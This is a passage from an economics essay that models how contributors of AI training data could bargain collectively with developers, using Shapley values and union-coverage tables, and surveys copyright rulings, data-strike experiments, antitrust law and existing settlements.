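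The same model fits the developer game. Contributors arrive in random order, and the developer arrives at some point when a share s of them is already there. Their data has earned nothing so far, so the developer gets credit for everything it is now worth, $10 billion × F(s). Every s from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If F(t) = t^a, the developer's share of the total is therefore

∫ s^a ds = 1/(1 + a), for s from 0 to 1

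and the contributors share the remaining a/(1 + a). With a = 0.1, the developer gets $9.09 billion and each contributor gets $9.09.

In the pool game each contributor got $100, mostly for arriving early, when data adds the most. Arriving early is worth much less here because the developer probably hasn't arrived yet. Someone who arrives after 1 per cent of the others would add $631 to a model, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that the developer has arrived to train it, so this position is worth $6.31 on average. Arriving halfway is worth $9.33, and arriving last is worth $10.

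Suppose all 100 million contributors form a single union. The game then has two players, and neither can earn anything without the other. Whoever arrives second adds the full $10 billion, so each side gets $5 billion. That is $50 per contributor, 5.5 times what they would get without the union.

That result depends on the elasticity a.

| Elasticity a | Each contributor, unorganised | Each contributor, in one union |
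|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9.09 | $50 |
| 0.5 | $33.33 | $50 |
| 1 | $50 | $50 |
| 2 | $66.67 | $50 |

Organising doesn't change the contributors' share when value grows in proportion to data, and it lowers their share when value grows faster. With a = 2, losing one contributor would cost the developer about $200, so individuals are already in a strong position, and a union replaces their many separate threats to leave with a single one. Measured scaling laws flatten as data grows, which puts AI training in the top rows of the table, at least for general text.

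The even split between the developer and the union is partly a convention. Hart (1973) proved in *Values of Mixed Games* that games with both an ocean and large players generally have infinitely many values, corresponding to different ways of placing the large players in the ocean. If the developer tended to arrive late, with a probability density of 2s instead of an even one, unorganised contributors would get $4.76 each. The usual argument for the even density is that the ordinary Shapley value approaches it as the number of contributors grows, since the developer is as likely as anyone else to arrive in any position. This is a good mathematical reason, but it doesn't establish how strong a real developer's bargaining position is.

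### Bargaining with contributors one at a time

Stole and Zwiebel (1993), in *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, start from actual negotiations, whereas the order of arrival is only a device for calculating averages. A firm bargains with each employee separately, and either side can reopen the talks at any time before production begins. If they agree, the firm and the employee split their joint gain equally. If they don't, the employee leaves and the firm bargains again with everyone who remains.

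Suppose Ana's data alone is worth $60 to a developer, Ben's alone is also worth $60, and the two together are worth $70. If Ana were the only contributor, she and the developer would get $30 each. With both contributors, if talks with Ben fail, the developer loses the $10 that his data adds, and Ana raises her price to $30 because she is now the only contributor. The developer would therefore also pay Ben something to avoid Ana's higher price. Splitting the gains from each deal equally gives Ana and Ben $13.33 each, more than the $10 that either of them adds to the finished model.

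These are also their Shapley values. In general, Stole and Zwiebel find that the firm's profit is the average of what it would earn with each size of workforce, from nobody to the full staff. For a very large workforce and no outside wage, this average is the same integral as above. But in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2015) showed that the sequence of meetings Stole and Zwiebel described does not lead to the Shapley value, although another sequence, which they call the Rolodex game, does.

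Stole and Zwiebel also show that separate bargaining distorts a firm's hiring and choice of technology. The firm hires too many people, because a larger staff makes each employee easier to lose, and it prefers "frontloaded" technology, which gets most of its output from the first few workers. A developer would have similar reasons to collect more data than it needs and to choose methods that depend little on data. Suppose the developer in the running example could build a better model, worth $12 billion, with an elasticity of 0.5. If the contributors bargain separately, the developer keeps $9.09 billion from the original model and only $8 billion from the better one, so it builds the worse model. If they bargain as a single union, it keeps half the value of either model and builds the better one, which is an argument for unions regardless of what share is fair.

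It is hard to imagine a developer negotiating individually with 100 million people. Stole and Zwiebel restrict their attention to employees who can bargain directly with the firm because they are important to it or because the firm is small. A novelist who supplied one token in 100 million could not bargain directly with the developer. She would more likely face a fixed offer or no offer, and her refusal would not cause the developer to renegotiate with everyone else. The $9.09 is therefore probably a high estimate of what unorganised contributors would get, and the gain from organising could be larger than the table shows.

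### Substitutes and complements

Economists who study trade unions reached a similar result before anyone applied it to data. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) model a firm that bargains with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organise together. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production, because a firm that can run its plant with either group can play them off against each other until they combine. They form separate unions if they are complements, because the plant needs both and each group can already stop production by itself.

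Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, gives a more general condition, which covers the Shapley value. It depends on the complementarity between two players, meaning the value they add jointly minus the total they would add separately. The two gain by merging when the other players reduce this complementarity, and lose when the other players increase it.

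Without a developer, Ana and Ben earn nothing, so their complementarity is zero. With a developer, they add $70 together but $60 each separately, so their complementarity is $70 − $120 = −$50. The developer has therefore reduced it by $50. In a game with three players, the contributors' total gain from bargaining as a union is one sixth of this reduction. Ana and Ben therefore gain $8.33 between them, which raises their payments from $13.33 to $17.50 each.

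In the pool game with Dora, Ana and Ben's complementarity was −$50 before she arrived. With her data included, they add $18 together and $10 each separately, so their complementarity is −$2. Dora has raised it by $48, and a sixth of that is the $8 they lost.

An earlier version of *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* explains why the pair gains by merging. A merger is an agreement that Ben always arrives when Ana does. Before the merger, if the order of arrival was Ben, developer, Ana, the developer got credit for the $60 that Ben's data made possible, and Ana got credit for $10. Now Ben waits for Ana, and the two of them get credit for $70. If the order was Ana, developer, Ben, the merger hurts them, because Ben now arrives before the developer, who gets credit for the $10 that used to go to Ben. The pair gains $60 in one of the six orders, loses $10 in another,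 and gets the same amount in the other four.

Mergers do worst when everyone is indispensable, like the three necessary painters. If a developer needs both of two archives to build a $90 model, the archives get $60 in total if they bargain separately but only $45 if they merge. The economist John Harsanyi noticed this effect, and Chae and Heidhues (2001) also find it in their model in *Nash Bargaining Solution with Coalitions and The Joint Bargaining Paradox*. Forming a coalition never benefits its members in what they call pure bargaining, but it can in other situations.

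According to Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, Chae and Heidhues attribute the loss to people exchanging several "rights to talk" for one when they merge. Vidal-Puga therefore made a coalition's chance of proposing proportional to its size. In his three-player example, two players who merge see their payments fall from about 1.135 to 1.125 each under the usual procedure, but rise to 1.167 under the new one. Vidal-Puga (2012), in a paper with the same title, shows that the new procedure removes the paradox in all games where players' contributions grow as coalitions grow.

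The $50 figure depends on how the union is counted. Under Vidal-Puga's procedure, a union of 100 million people would make nearly every proposal and get nearly all of the $10 billion. No developer would agree to negotiate on those terms. But counting the union as a single bargainer, equal to the developer, is also an assumption, and it is the only reason the union gets half.

*Syndication and Bargaining With a Monopolist*, a 1990 doctoral dissertation, finds the same pattern with another model of bargaining. If the monopolist is risk-neutral, traders gain by forming a syndicate when each adds less value as others join, lose when each adds more, and are unaffected when their contributions simply add up. A risk-averse monopolist also fears losing one large supplier more than losing many small ones separately, so size alone gives a syndicate some power. The dissertation suggests this might explain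 volume discounts. A developer whose entire business depends on one model may well be risk-averse. If so, the calculations here understate what unions can achieve.

### Unions that leave people out

No union will sign up 100 million people. Suppose one represents a share u of the contributors and the others stay in the ocean. The union arrives when a share s of the outsiders is present, and the probability that the developer is already there is also s. The union's share of the total is therefore

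∫ s [F((1 − u)s + u) − F((1 − u)s)] ds, for s from 0 to 1

The bracket is the difference in value between a model trained on both those outsiders' data and the union's, and one trained on the outsiders' data alone. The payments below use F(t) = t^0.1.

| Contributors in the union | Each member | Each outsider | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $9.09 | $9.09 billion |
| 10% | $8.70 | $9.23 | $9.08 billion |
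| 50% | $9.24 | $11.88 | $8.94 billion |
| 90% | $13.34 | $38 | $8.42 billion |
| 99% | $20.14 | $276 | $7.73 billion |
| 100% | $50 | – | $5 billion |

A union of ten million people leaves its members slightly worse off than if they had never organised. This is because, under Segal's condition, the developer makes it profitable for them to merge, but the 90 million people outside the union have the opposite effect, as Dora did. For a small union, the two effects nearly cancel. Members don't gain until the union covers about 46 per cent of all contributors.

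This fits Wooders and Zame's finding that a small group in a large game gains almost nothing by acting as a single player. Their theorem doesn't cover games with an indispensable developer, but the small union's share here is still within 5 per cent of what its members would get separately.

A small union can be powerful if nobody outside it has similar data. The million people who write in the rare language are only 1 per cent of the contributors, but they and the developer are in effect playing a separate game for the $1 billion that their language brings in. Unorganised, they get about $91 each. If they all join one union, it gets half of the $1 billion, or $500 per member. A union of a million people drawn at random would gain nothing. Organisers should therefore focus less on the number of members than on the fraction of people with similar data who join.

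### Why staying out can pay

At 90 per cent coverage, an outsider gets almost three times as much as a member. Any member would gain by leaving, because one departure hardly changes the coverage. If enough members leave for this reason, the union shrinks until it no longer gives its members an advantage.

Economists know this problem from cartels. In a passage quoted by d'Aspremont and Gabszewicz (1986), in *On the Stability of Collusion*, George Stigler wrote that the promoter of a merger is likely to get "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm. The outsiders enjoy the higher price without having to restrict their own sales. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz give an example in which a cartel sets the price for an industry of identical firms and the others accept it. By their formulas, a cartel of 90 per cent of the firms raises its members' profits by 25 per cent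 and the outsiders' profits by 57 per cent. The only cartels that no firm wants to leave or join have three members, however many firms there are, and in a large industry three firms have practically no effect on the price. (The number three comes from the example's particular demand and cost curves.)

They also describe a case in which organising makes members worse off. Equal numbers of workers and owners of capital produce under constant returns to scale, and some people on each side form a syndicate. One unorganised worker and one unorganised owner can leave and produce a unit on their own, so together they must receive at least that much. The members of at least one syndicate then get less than the unorganised people on their own side. In a large economy, they also get less than they would have without any syndicates. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz trace the general idea to Robert Aumann's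 *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973), which showed that sellers who combine into a monopoly can do worse than under competition.

The numbers for data unions are less robust than the cartel results because they depend on the steep beginning of the curve. About $34 of the outsider's $38 comes from orders of arrival in which the union has not yet joined and the developer has to build a model from the outsiders' data alone. On the running example's curve, even a tenth of the data supports a model worth $7.9 billion, so the outsiders are valuable replacements for the union. The result becomes absurd as the union covers more of the contributors. If everyone but one person joined, the formula would pay that person $264 million.

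Suppose instead that a model trained on less than a tenth of the data can't be sold at all. A union with 90 per cent of the contributors is then indispensable, and the payments reverse.

| | Each member | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Half of contributors in the union | $12 | $35 |
| 90% of contributors in the union | $55 | $3.41 |

Contributors can still gain by staying out of a union that covers half of them, because a developer can train a good model on the other half's data. They stop gaining once the outsiders' data is no longer enough to train one. A union might therefore be very hard to build but fairly easy to maintain, if it ever reached that size. The size required depends on how good a model has to be before customers will pay for it, and competition between developers has probably been raising that standard.

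### The developer's fallback

The developer usually has some data that no contributor can take away, such as books out of copyright, its own users' records or text it has already licensed. Call the value of the best model it could build from this data its fallback, and write f for the fallback as a share of the $10 billion. A union of all the remaining contributors adds only 1 − f, and the two sides split that, so the union gets

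(1 − f)/2

The flat curve makes the fallback large even when the developer holds little data.

| Share of the data the developer already holds | Fallback f | Each other contributor, unorganised | Each other contributor, in one union |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $9.09 | $50 |
| 1% | 63% | $8.84 | $18.64 |
| 10% | 79% | $7.79 | $11.43 |
| 50% | 93% | $6.01 | $6.70 |

If the developer holds a tenth of the data, organising everybody else brings in an extra $3.64 per person, less than the $5 it might cost to check a member's identity. The gain is larger than the table shows if the developer's data differs in kind from the contributors' data (old books contain little about current software, for example). It may also be smaller, because a developer with a trained model can keep selling it during a dispute, whatever data it was trained on.

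If the developer signs contracts with the 10 per cent of contributors who stayed out of the union before it negotiates with the other 90 per cent, it can fall back on the outsiders' data if those negotiations fail. Each member then gets $11.43 instead of the $13.34 in the earlier table. The Shapley value doesn't depend on the order in which contracts are signed, but that order would matter a great deal to a negotiator.

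Competition between developers raises the contributors' share whether or not they organise. With two developers that could each build the same model and no fallback, a full union would get two thirds of the value, or $66.67 per person. Unorganised contributors would get $13.42 each. Competition helps people who bargain alone much less than organising would. This assumes that the two developers don't form a bargaining union of their own.

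### Binding the members

In the developer game, a stable division that pays all contributors equally can give them at most $10 each. The union's $50 is far above this limit, so the developer and some members could do better by making a separate deal. The developer could offer 17 million members $100 each, twice the union rate. Their data would support a model worth about $8.4 billion. After paying them, the developer would keep $6.7 billion instead of $5 billion, and the other 83 million people would get nothing.

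The $50 can last only if members have given up the right to make such deals. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz express this by changing the definition of the core so that, once a group has formed, no coalition can include only some of its members. In the running example, the only coalitions left are the developer alone, the union alone and both together, and any division of the $10 billion between the two sides is stable, including a union rate of $50 or $5.

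An exclusive licence could bind members in this way. A union that only recommends a price leaves them free to accept the developer's $100. The calculation also leaves out the private offers that members give up by signing an exclusive licence. Those with the most distinctive data would give up the most, so they might ask for more than an equal share before joining, or form a smaller union with others like them.

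### Data about other people

So far, contributors have earned little individually because the developer loses little when any one of them refuses. With personal data, refusing may also do little to protect the person who refuses. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2021) studies a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. Each consumer's data helps to predict what similar consumers would pay. Economists call this a data externality, which *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) defines as one user's data revealing information about others.

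Suppose 100 people have similar tastes, and each would lose $5 if a shop learned what people like them are willing to pay. Once 99 of them have sold their data, the shop can predict the last person's behaviour almost as well without her data. Refusing might save her five cents, so she will sell for six cents. Everyone else is in the same position, so the buyer pays $6 in total and the group loses $500.

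Bergemann and colleagues show that this gap widens as the number of consumers grows, until the company that buys the data captures the data's entire value. The company can even gain by adding the same random error to everyone's data. The producer pays less for the worse data, but each person's data becomes easier to predict from other people's, so the company pays consumers less. Stole and Zwiebel's firm similarly chooses worse technology to make its employees easier to lose.

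Training data can have the same effect. An illustrator may dislike a model that produces cheap illustrations, but withholding her own drawings won't stop it from competing with her if thousands of others have supplied theirs. Since refusing wouldn't prevent the harm, she might accept a very low price. The developer also offers her little, because her drawings add little to the model.

Bergemann and colleagues describe a related model by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, in which people who value privacy differently trade data with a platform, and the result can be inefficient. They also cite a 2018 proposal by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues for sources of countervailing power, including unions of people who supply data. A union of all 100 shoppers could prevent the $500 loss by refusing to sell, so it would reject any offer below $500. If the data were worth only $300 to the shop, the two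 would not trade, which is the efficient outcome. Without the union, the shop would buy the data for $6.

Coverage matters here too, because a union of 50 shoppers couldn't protect its members if the other 50 sold their data. Those sales would reveal most of what the shop wanted to know. A union also shouldn't always refuse to share data. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, consumers can learn about their own preferences from other people's data, much as drivers get better traffic reports when they share their locations. Individuals may then share too little, and a union that considered only the harm from sharing would make this worse.

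More competition among the companies that collect data may not solve the problem. In Fallah and colleagues' model, users get services from several platforms, which sell the users' data to a buyer. Having more platforms benefits the buyer, but not necessarily the users. When the buyer values the data highly and users care about privacy, every platform enters the market, and users end up no better off than if they had joined none.

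## What gives a threat to withhold data its force

In the developer game, contributors who turn down an offer take their data with them. A real developer may already have copied the data, may be legally free to copy it, or may find the same information elsewhere. If one of these is true of all the data, the developer's fallback is the full $10 billion, and a union gets nothing even if every contributor has joined.

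Often nobody knows whether the developer is free to use the data. Suppose that it would train without a licence if talks failed, and that a court would then stop the model with probability p. The fallback is worth (1 − p) × $10 billion on average, so a union of all 100 million contributors gets

p × $50 per person

A one-in-five chance of winning is worth $10 each, about what contributors with secure rights would get without any union. (This leaves out legal costs and damages. The prospect of large damages could raise the figure considerably.)

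### Rights over training

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In September 2026 a federal appeals court became the first to rule on whether AI training can qualify, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up Ross Intelligence had built a search engine for court decisions to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Ross's contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and sample answers, and took many of the questions from Westlaw's short summaries of legal points. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that copyright protects the summaries and that the use was not fair, because Ross aspired to compete directly and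 used the summaries for a very similar purpose.

Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects that the court misapplied the rule that no one can own a phrase when there are only a few ways to express the idea. Ross's software returned passages from court decisions and generated no text of its own. The ruling therefore helps rights holders most when a developer wants specialist material for a rival product, and is a less direct precedent for a novelist facing a general-purpose chatbot.

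Other rulings have favored different sides. Hollich's presentation for Creative Commons, *AI, Copyright, and the Commons*, lists *Bartz v. Anthropic* in the US and *ANI Media v. OpenAI* in India as decisions that training is lawful. A German court found that OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model and reproducing them. A UK court held that the image model Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy, because it doesn't store the works.

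In the EU, a 2019 directive permits copying for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its chatbot Gemini. In November 2026 the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of articles, which does not include training. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses training anyway and, according to Hollich's summary, concludes that the text-mining exception allows it.

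Szpunar is less favourable to chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that an answer could breach publishers' rights if it lets readers skip the article, and that scraping past a paywall could also breach them. Anyone may still use the facts in an article. The opinion is not binding, and EconoTimes' *EU Court Adviser Says Gemini Answers May Breach Press Publishers' Rights* (2026) notes that the judges have yet to rule.

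A right to refuse is worth little to a publisher that cannot afford to use it. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 market assumptions in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them unsourced. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, but no competition authority has found that they can.

### Locks, leaks and old copies

Many websites try to keep AI crawlers out with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit the site. Crawlers can ignore it, unlike a login or a paywall. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that many large publishers experimented with blocking, and the practice has spread quickly since mid-2023.

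In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took a large collection of educational web text and deleted every document from sites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens. The sites that lost the most tokens were largely in news, science and technology, and health.

But much of the blocked text remained after the deletion. The share of documents with a run of 50 words in common with a *New York Times* page fell only from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Many of the remaining matches were there because other sites had republished the articles. Leaks like this badly weaken a union's threat when the curve is flat: if 1 per cent of its data stays available and is a fair sample of the rest, the developer's fallback is already 63 per cent.

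Blocking also comes too late for data the developer has already collected. *Data Leverage* (2020) points out that a strike's effect depends on whether regulators can force companies to delete their models or retrain them regularly. There is at least one precedent for forced deletion. *Can "Conscious Data Contribution" Help Users to Exert "Data Leverage"* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its facial recognition data and the model trained on it. Ordering the deletion of a model worth billions because of one contributor's text would be far more drastic.

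A different model design could make it easier to withdraw data after training. Ordinary training mixes what a model learns from all its sources in one shared pool of artificial neurons, so nobody can cleanly remove what it learned from a single source. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) proposes giving each source some neurons of its own, which are active only when the model trains on that source. The developer can then remove those neurons without retraining the model. This would let contributors renew or cancel a licence each year, but a developer who benefits from permanently keeping what the model learned has little reason to adopt the design unless a contract or a law requires it.

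### Experiments with organised withdrawal

In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) ran the first detailed simulations of users withholding data, using a million film ratings by 6,040 people and a larger set of 20 million. They removed random groups of between 0.01 and 99 per cent of users, retrained the recommendation system and measured how many of the films that people liked appeared near the top of their recommendations.

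With everyone's data, the smaller system found 77.4 per cent of those films. After a strike by 30 per cent of users, it found 76.7 per cent. Ranking films by their average rating, with no personalisation, would have found about 76 per cent, so the strike removed half of the benefit of personalisation. In the larger dataset, a strike by the same percentage of users removed 37 per cent of that benefit.

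Most of that damage fell on the strikers, who kept using the service but no longer got personal recommendations. Among people who did not strike, the loss was 25 per cent in the small dataset and only 4 per cent in the large one. Their loss in the large dataset reached 25 per cent only when 77 per cent of users went on strike. A writer who withholds a novel from a language model cannot cause a similar loss, because the model answers her questions about as well as before.

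Strikes by concentrated groups had more effect on a narrow target. When half of the horror fans in the smaller dataset went on strike, accuracy fell about seven times as much for the remaining horror fans as for everyone else, though still by only a quarter of one per cent. A boycott, in which people stop using the service altogether, had a much larger effect than any of these strikes. With 30 per cent of users gone, the measure fell from 77.4 to 53.9 per cent, mainly because the service had lost those customers.

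In 2021, Vincent and Hecht simulated the opposite tactic, giving data to a small competitor, for film ratings, Pinterest recommendations, image recognition and the detection of abusive comments. In each case, 5 per cent of the users or data brought the competitor halfway from its starting performance to that of a company with all the data, and 20 per cent brought it at least 80 per cent of the way. Deleting the same data from the large company as well added almost nothing, narrowing the gap by at most five further percentage points at 30 per cent participation.

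These groups were random, and the result follows from the shape of the curve, because a strike removes data from the flat end while a donation adds data at the steep end. Donating data could also raise its price by making two developers compete for it. But the competitor has to be able to train the model. One of the more expensive models the 2021 paper mentions cost $245,000 to train, and a small company that has the data for a modern language model may still be unable to pay for the computing power.

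### What opt-outs cost a language model

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of withdrawing data on language models with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one model on the full web collection, one without the sites that had opted out, and one that also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4 per cent of the tokens. Average scores on ten general benchmarks were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6. Scores fell on narrower tests of facts from tables and lists and of resistance to deliberately altered facts.

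Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, so other text replaced whatever was missing. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a developer that already uses all the text it can find. Each condition also had only one model, and the score on one benchmark rose by more than five points after the opt-outs, which suggests a good deal of noise.

Medical sites had more effect. Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and continued its training with or without the blocked medical pages. Including the pages raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0, and on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter run, the biomedical gain disappeared and the other shrank to 0.6 points. I would not price medical data from these figures, but they fit the view that a specialist group matters more than its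 share of the tokens suggests.

The news result is probably the most useful for organisers, and the most discouraging. More than a thousand publishers could leave a training set together without visibly affecting general scores or results on tests of real-world and time-sensitive facts. Accuracy on questions drawn from *New York Times* articles fell from 28.9 to 27.5 per cent, but with 1,000 questions that drop could easily be due to chance. The tests used older facts that other sites had repeated, so they don't show what happens when a model lacks news from after its training.

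Some researchers study groups that try to steer a model by altering their data instead of withholding it. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that errors in carrying out the plan weaken such a group, especially errors in the labels, so organisers may do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to several groups with different sizes and strategies, and tests it on artificial and US Census data. Both papers concern classifiers, and it's hard to say what group size they imply for a large language model.

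### Substitutes and new material

Musicians have tried withholding new work from an industry with a large stock of old work. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, under James Petrillo, stopped its members from making records. The record companies released stockpiled music and had singers perform with vocal groups instead of bands. Decca settled after about a year, but the two largest companies held out until November 1944. *Dream machine* (2026) recommends Petrillo's approach as a model for people whose work trains AI.

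An AI developer has more substitutes than the record companies had. It can use works out of copyright, buy a licence from someone else, or generate synthetic text with another model. *Dream machine* describes experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lost rare and distinctive examples, though it adds that developers seem to be finding ways around this. Synthetic data is probably a good replacement for more algebra exercises, but it cannot replace a report of last night's election.

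This makes the need for new material one of the few things that strengthen a strike over time. Suppose the model in the running example loses a fifth of its remaining value each year without new data, and the developer has no other source. On the first day of a strike, the developer's fallback is 100 per cent of the model's original value. After a year it is 80 per cent, and a full union could get $10 per person. After three years the union could get about $24 per person. Contributors who earn nothing from AI can wait that long without losing income, but a publisher that blocks crawlers may lose readers in the meantime.

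### The case for collective bargaining over information

Vincent and colleagues (2025) base their proposal on the point that competition pushes the price of copyable information towards zero. If two archives contain the same facts, each can gain by undercutting the other's price, until neither recovers the cost of collecting those facts.

Copyright and the difficulty of extracting useful knowledge from a mass of documents both slow this process. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to weaken both protections, because a model can find what is useful in public text and restate the parts that copyright doesn't cover. Secrecy, public funding and monopoly would then matter more as incentives to produce information. They also warn of an extreme concentration of capital, but this is much more speculative, and the argument about prices doesn't depend on it.

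The proposed remedy is trusted intermediaries that would hold data for large groups, keeping it neither secret nor open to everyone. They would negotiate what developers may use the data for, what developers must report and what developers will pay in future. Members would also have to stop developers from getting the same material without negotiating. A buyer cannot judge information before seeing it and has no need to pay for it afterwards, so the intermediaries would need technical ways to let developers inspect data without keeping it.

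Vincent and colleagues consider two alternatives. Governments could regulate or tax developers directly, but developers have political influence and rules are hard to coordinate between countries. Open models could spread the benefits of AI, but they may lag behind closed ones, and people still need capital to profit from them.

*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more pessimistic account of bargaining. Even publishers may have little power if the industry can do without licences, and better estimates of data's value would not change that. The paper also predicts that collective action will be as hard to organise as it was for labour, and notes that companies have begun to rewrite their terms of service to require users to consent to training.

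Licences could also protect the largest developers. A flat fee of $100 million is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and all of it for one that earns $100 million. A royalty set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this problem, but established developers may also keep models trained on data that newcomers would have to buy. Vincent and colleagues suggest that intermediaries could release some data freely to everyone except market leaders, which would help if small firms did not pass the data on.

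Holdouts are a problem when several owners each control something indispensable. If a $10 billion model needs nine archives and their owners bargain separately, the Shapley value gives the developer and each owner a tenth, or $1 billion. If the developer had to spend $2 billion before bargaining, it would not start the project. If the nine owners bargained as one union, the developer would get $5 billion and go ahead. An individual novelist who holds out can't block the model this way, because the developer can leave the novel out.

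Winning payment may hurt some contributors. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models a platform where creators who leave take their training data with them. If the platform pays for data, a creator whose work no longer sells may stay as a supplier, and her data continues to improve the AI that replaced her. A union that cares about its members' jobs might therefore want limits on use more than money.

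Developers have a reason to accept stricter rules, since rivals can train on their models' outputs. Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* describes a hypothetical developer about to lose $5 billion in contracts to a cheaper model trained on its outputs. The developer would benefit from rules that prevented this, even if they also required it to pay $3 billion for data. This seems right for a developer whose outputs others copy, but that developer would benefit more from rules that protected only outputs.

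### Bargaining together without breaking the law

A data union whose members are self-employed may be an illegal cartel. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on prices. Employees' unions have an exemption, but writers who jointly set a licence fee for their books generally do not. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against self-employed lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused to take court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. A data strike for higher pay looks similar. A strike over privacy may be safer, because the Court has given political boycotts more protection.

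Whether contributors can legally withhold data together depends largely on whether they are selling labour or goods. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied the labour exemption from antitrust law to jockeys who were independent contractors, because their dispute concerned pay for their work. People who write new training examples to order could make the same argument, but it would be harder to make for a novel that has been on sale for twenty years.

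EU competition law also treats a self-employed person as a business. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines protect some collective agreements on working conditions, including those between people who work alone and much larger customers. The guidelines exclude activities that merely exploit an asset, such as renting out a flat, so they might also exclude licensing an archive. They are more permissive toward authors and performers who negotiate under the 2019 copyright directive, but it's unclear how far this covers deals with AI developers.

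EU competition law does not normally treat a private individual whose data trains a model as a business, but it probably does treat a union that sells the data of millions as one. Data protection law gives each person the right, in many circumstances, to have their data erased or moved to another company, and a union could coordinate the use of those rights without fixing any price.

Joint licensing can be lawful in the US. In 1979 the Supreme Court declined to treat blanket licences for music as automatically illegal, partly because composers could still license their songs individually. But the same freedom lets a developer weaken a data union by making private offers to its members one by one. Requiring members to license only through the union prevents this, but makes the union look more like a cartel.

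Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition authorities for a "safe harbor", meaning guidance or rules confirming that joint bargaining over data is legal. They add that US states might be able to authorise it themselves, and concede that a cartel of information producers could also be harmful. But contributors gain most from uniting when their data is interchangeable, and competition laws exist to prevent interchangeable sellers from agreeing not to compete. Owners of complementary archives have a better legal case because a joint licence can lower the total price, but this also means they gain less from uniting.

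### Which groups can refuse effectively

Groups with unpublished specialist records, such as hospitals with case notes or manufacturers with fault reports, have the strongest position. They can deny a developer access without relying on copyright, and few others have the same information. Experts who write training material to order can also stop supplying it at once, although the developer may find other experts.

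Even a small group with distinctive data loses much of its leverage if its text is already public. The million rare-language contributors could get $500 each by bargaining together, but if the developer has already collected a tenth of their text and is allowed to keep it, the people who supplied the rest would get only about $114 each. New material in the language would restore some of their leverage, particularly if they published it behind a login.

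News publishers have some leverage over AI answers about current events because refusing access takes effect immediately. Szpunar's opinion would strengthen that leverage if the court agrees with it. Publishers lose this leverage over an exclusive story as soon as others repeat the facts. Withholding old articles from training gives them much less leverage, as the removal of 1,158 such articles suggests.

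Most novelists, bloggers and forum users can't take back the copies developers already have or prevent others from supplying similar text, so their bargaining power comes mainly from the law. If court rulings raised the chance of blocking an unlicensed model from 10 to 50 per cent, a union of everyone in the running example could expect $25 per person instead of $5.

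## How existing collectives set and divide payments

The largest sum an AI developer has agreed to pay authors came from a lawsuit, which is consistent with the idea that most writers' bargaining power depends on the law. Publishers and collecting societies have also tried joint licences and direct deals, and some campaigners want a levy. Each approach needs a total and a rule for dividing it. The Copyright Royalty Board uses Shapley analysis for some music licences, but the AI payment schemes use much simpler rules.

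### The Anthropic settlement

In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. The next year, a judge found that training on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of them from pirate websites. The Associated Press, in *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), reports that a federal court approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have filed claims for about 91 per cent of them.

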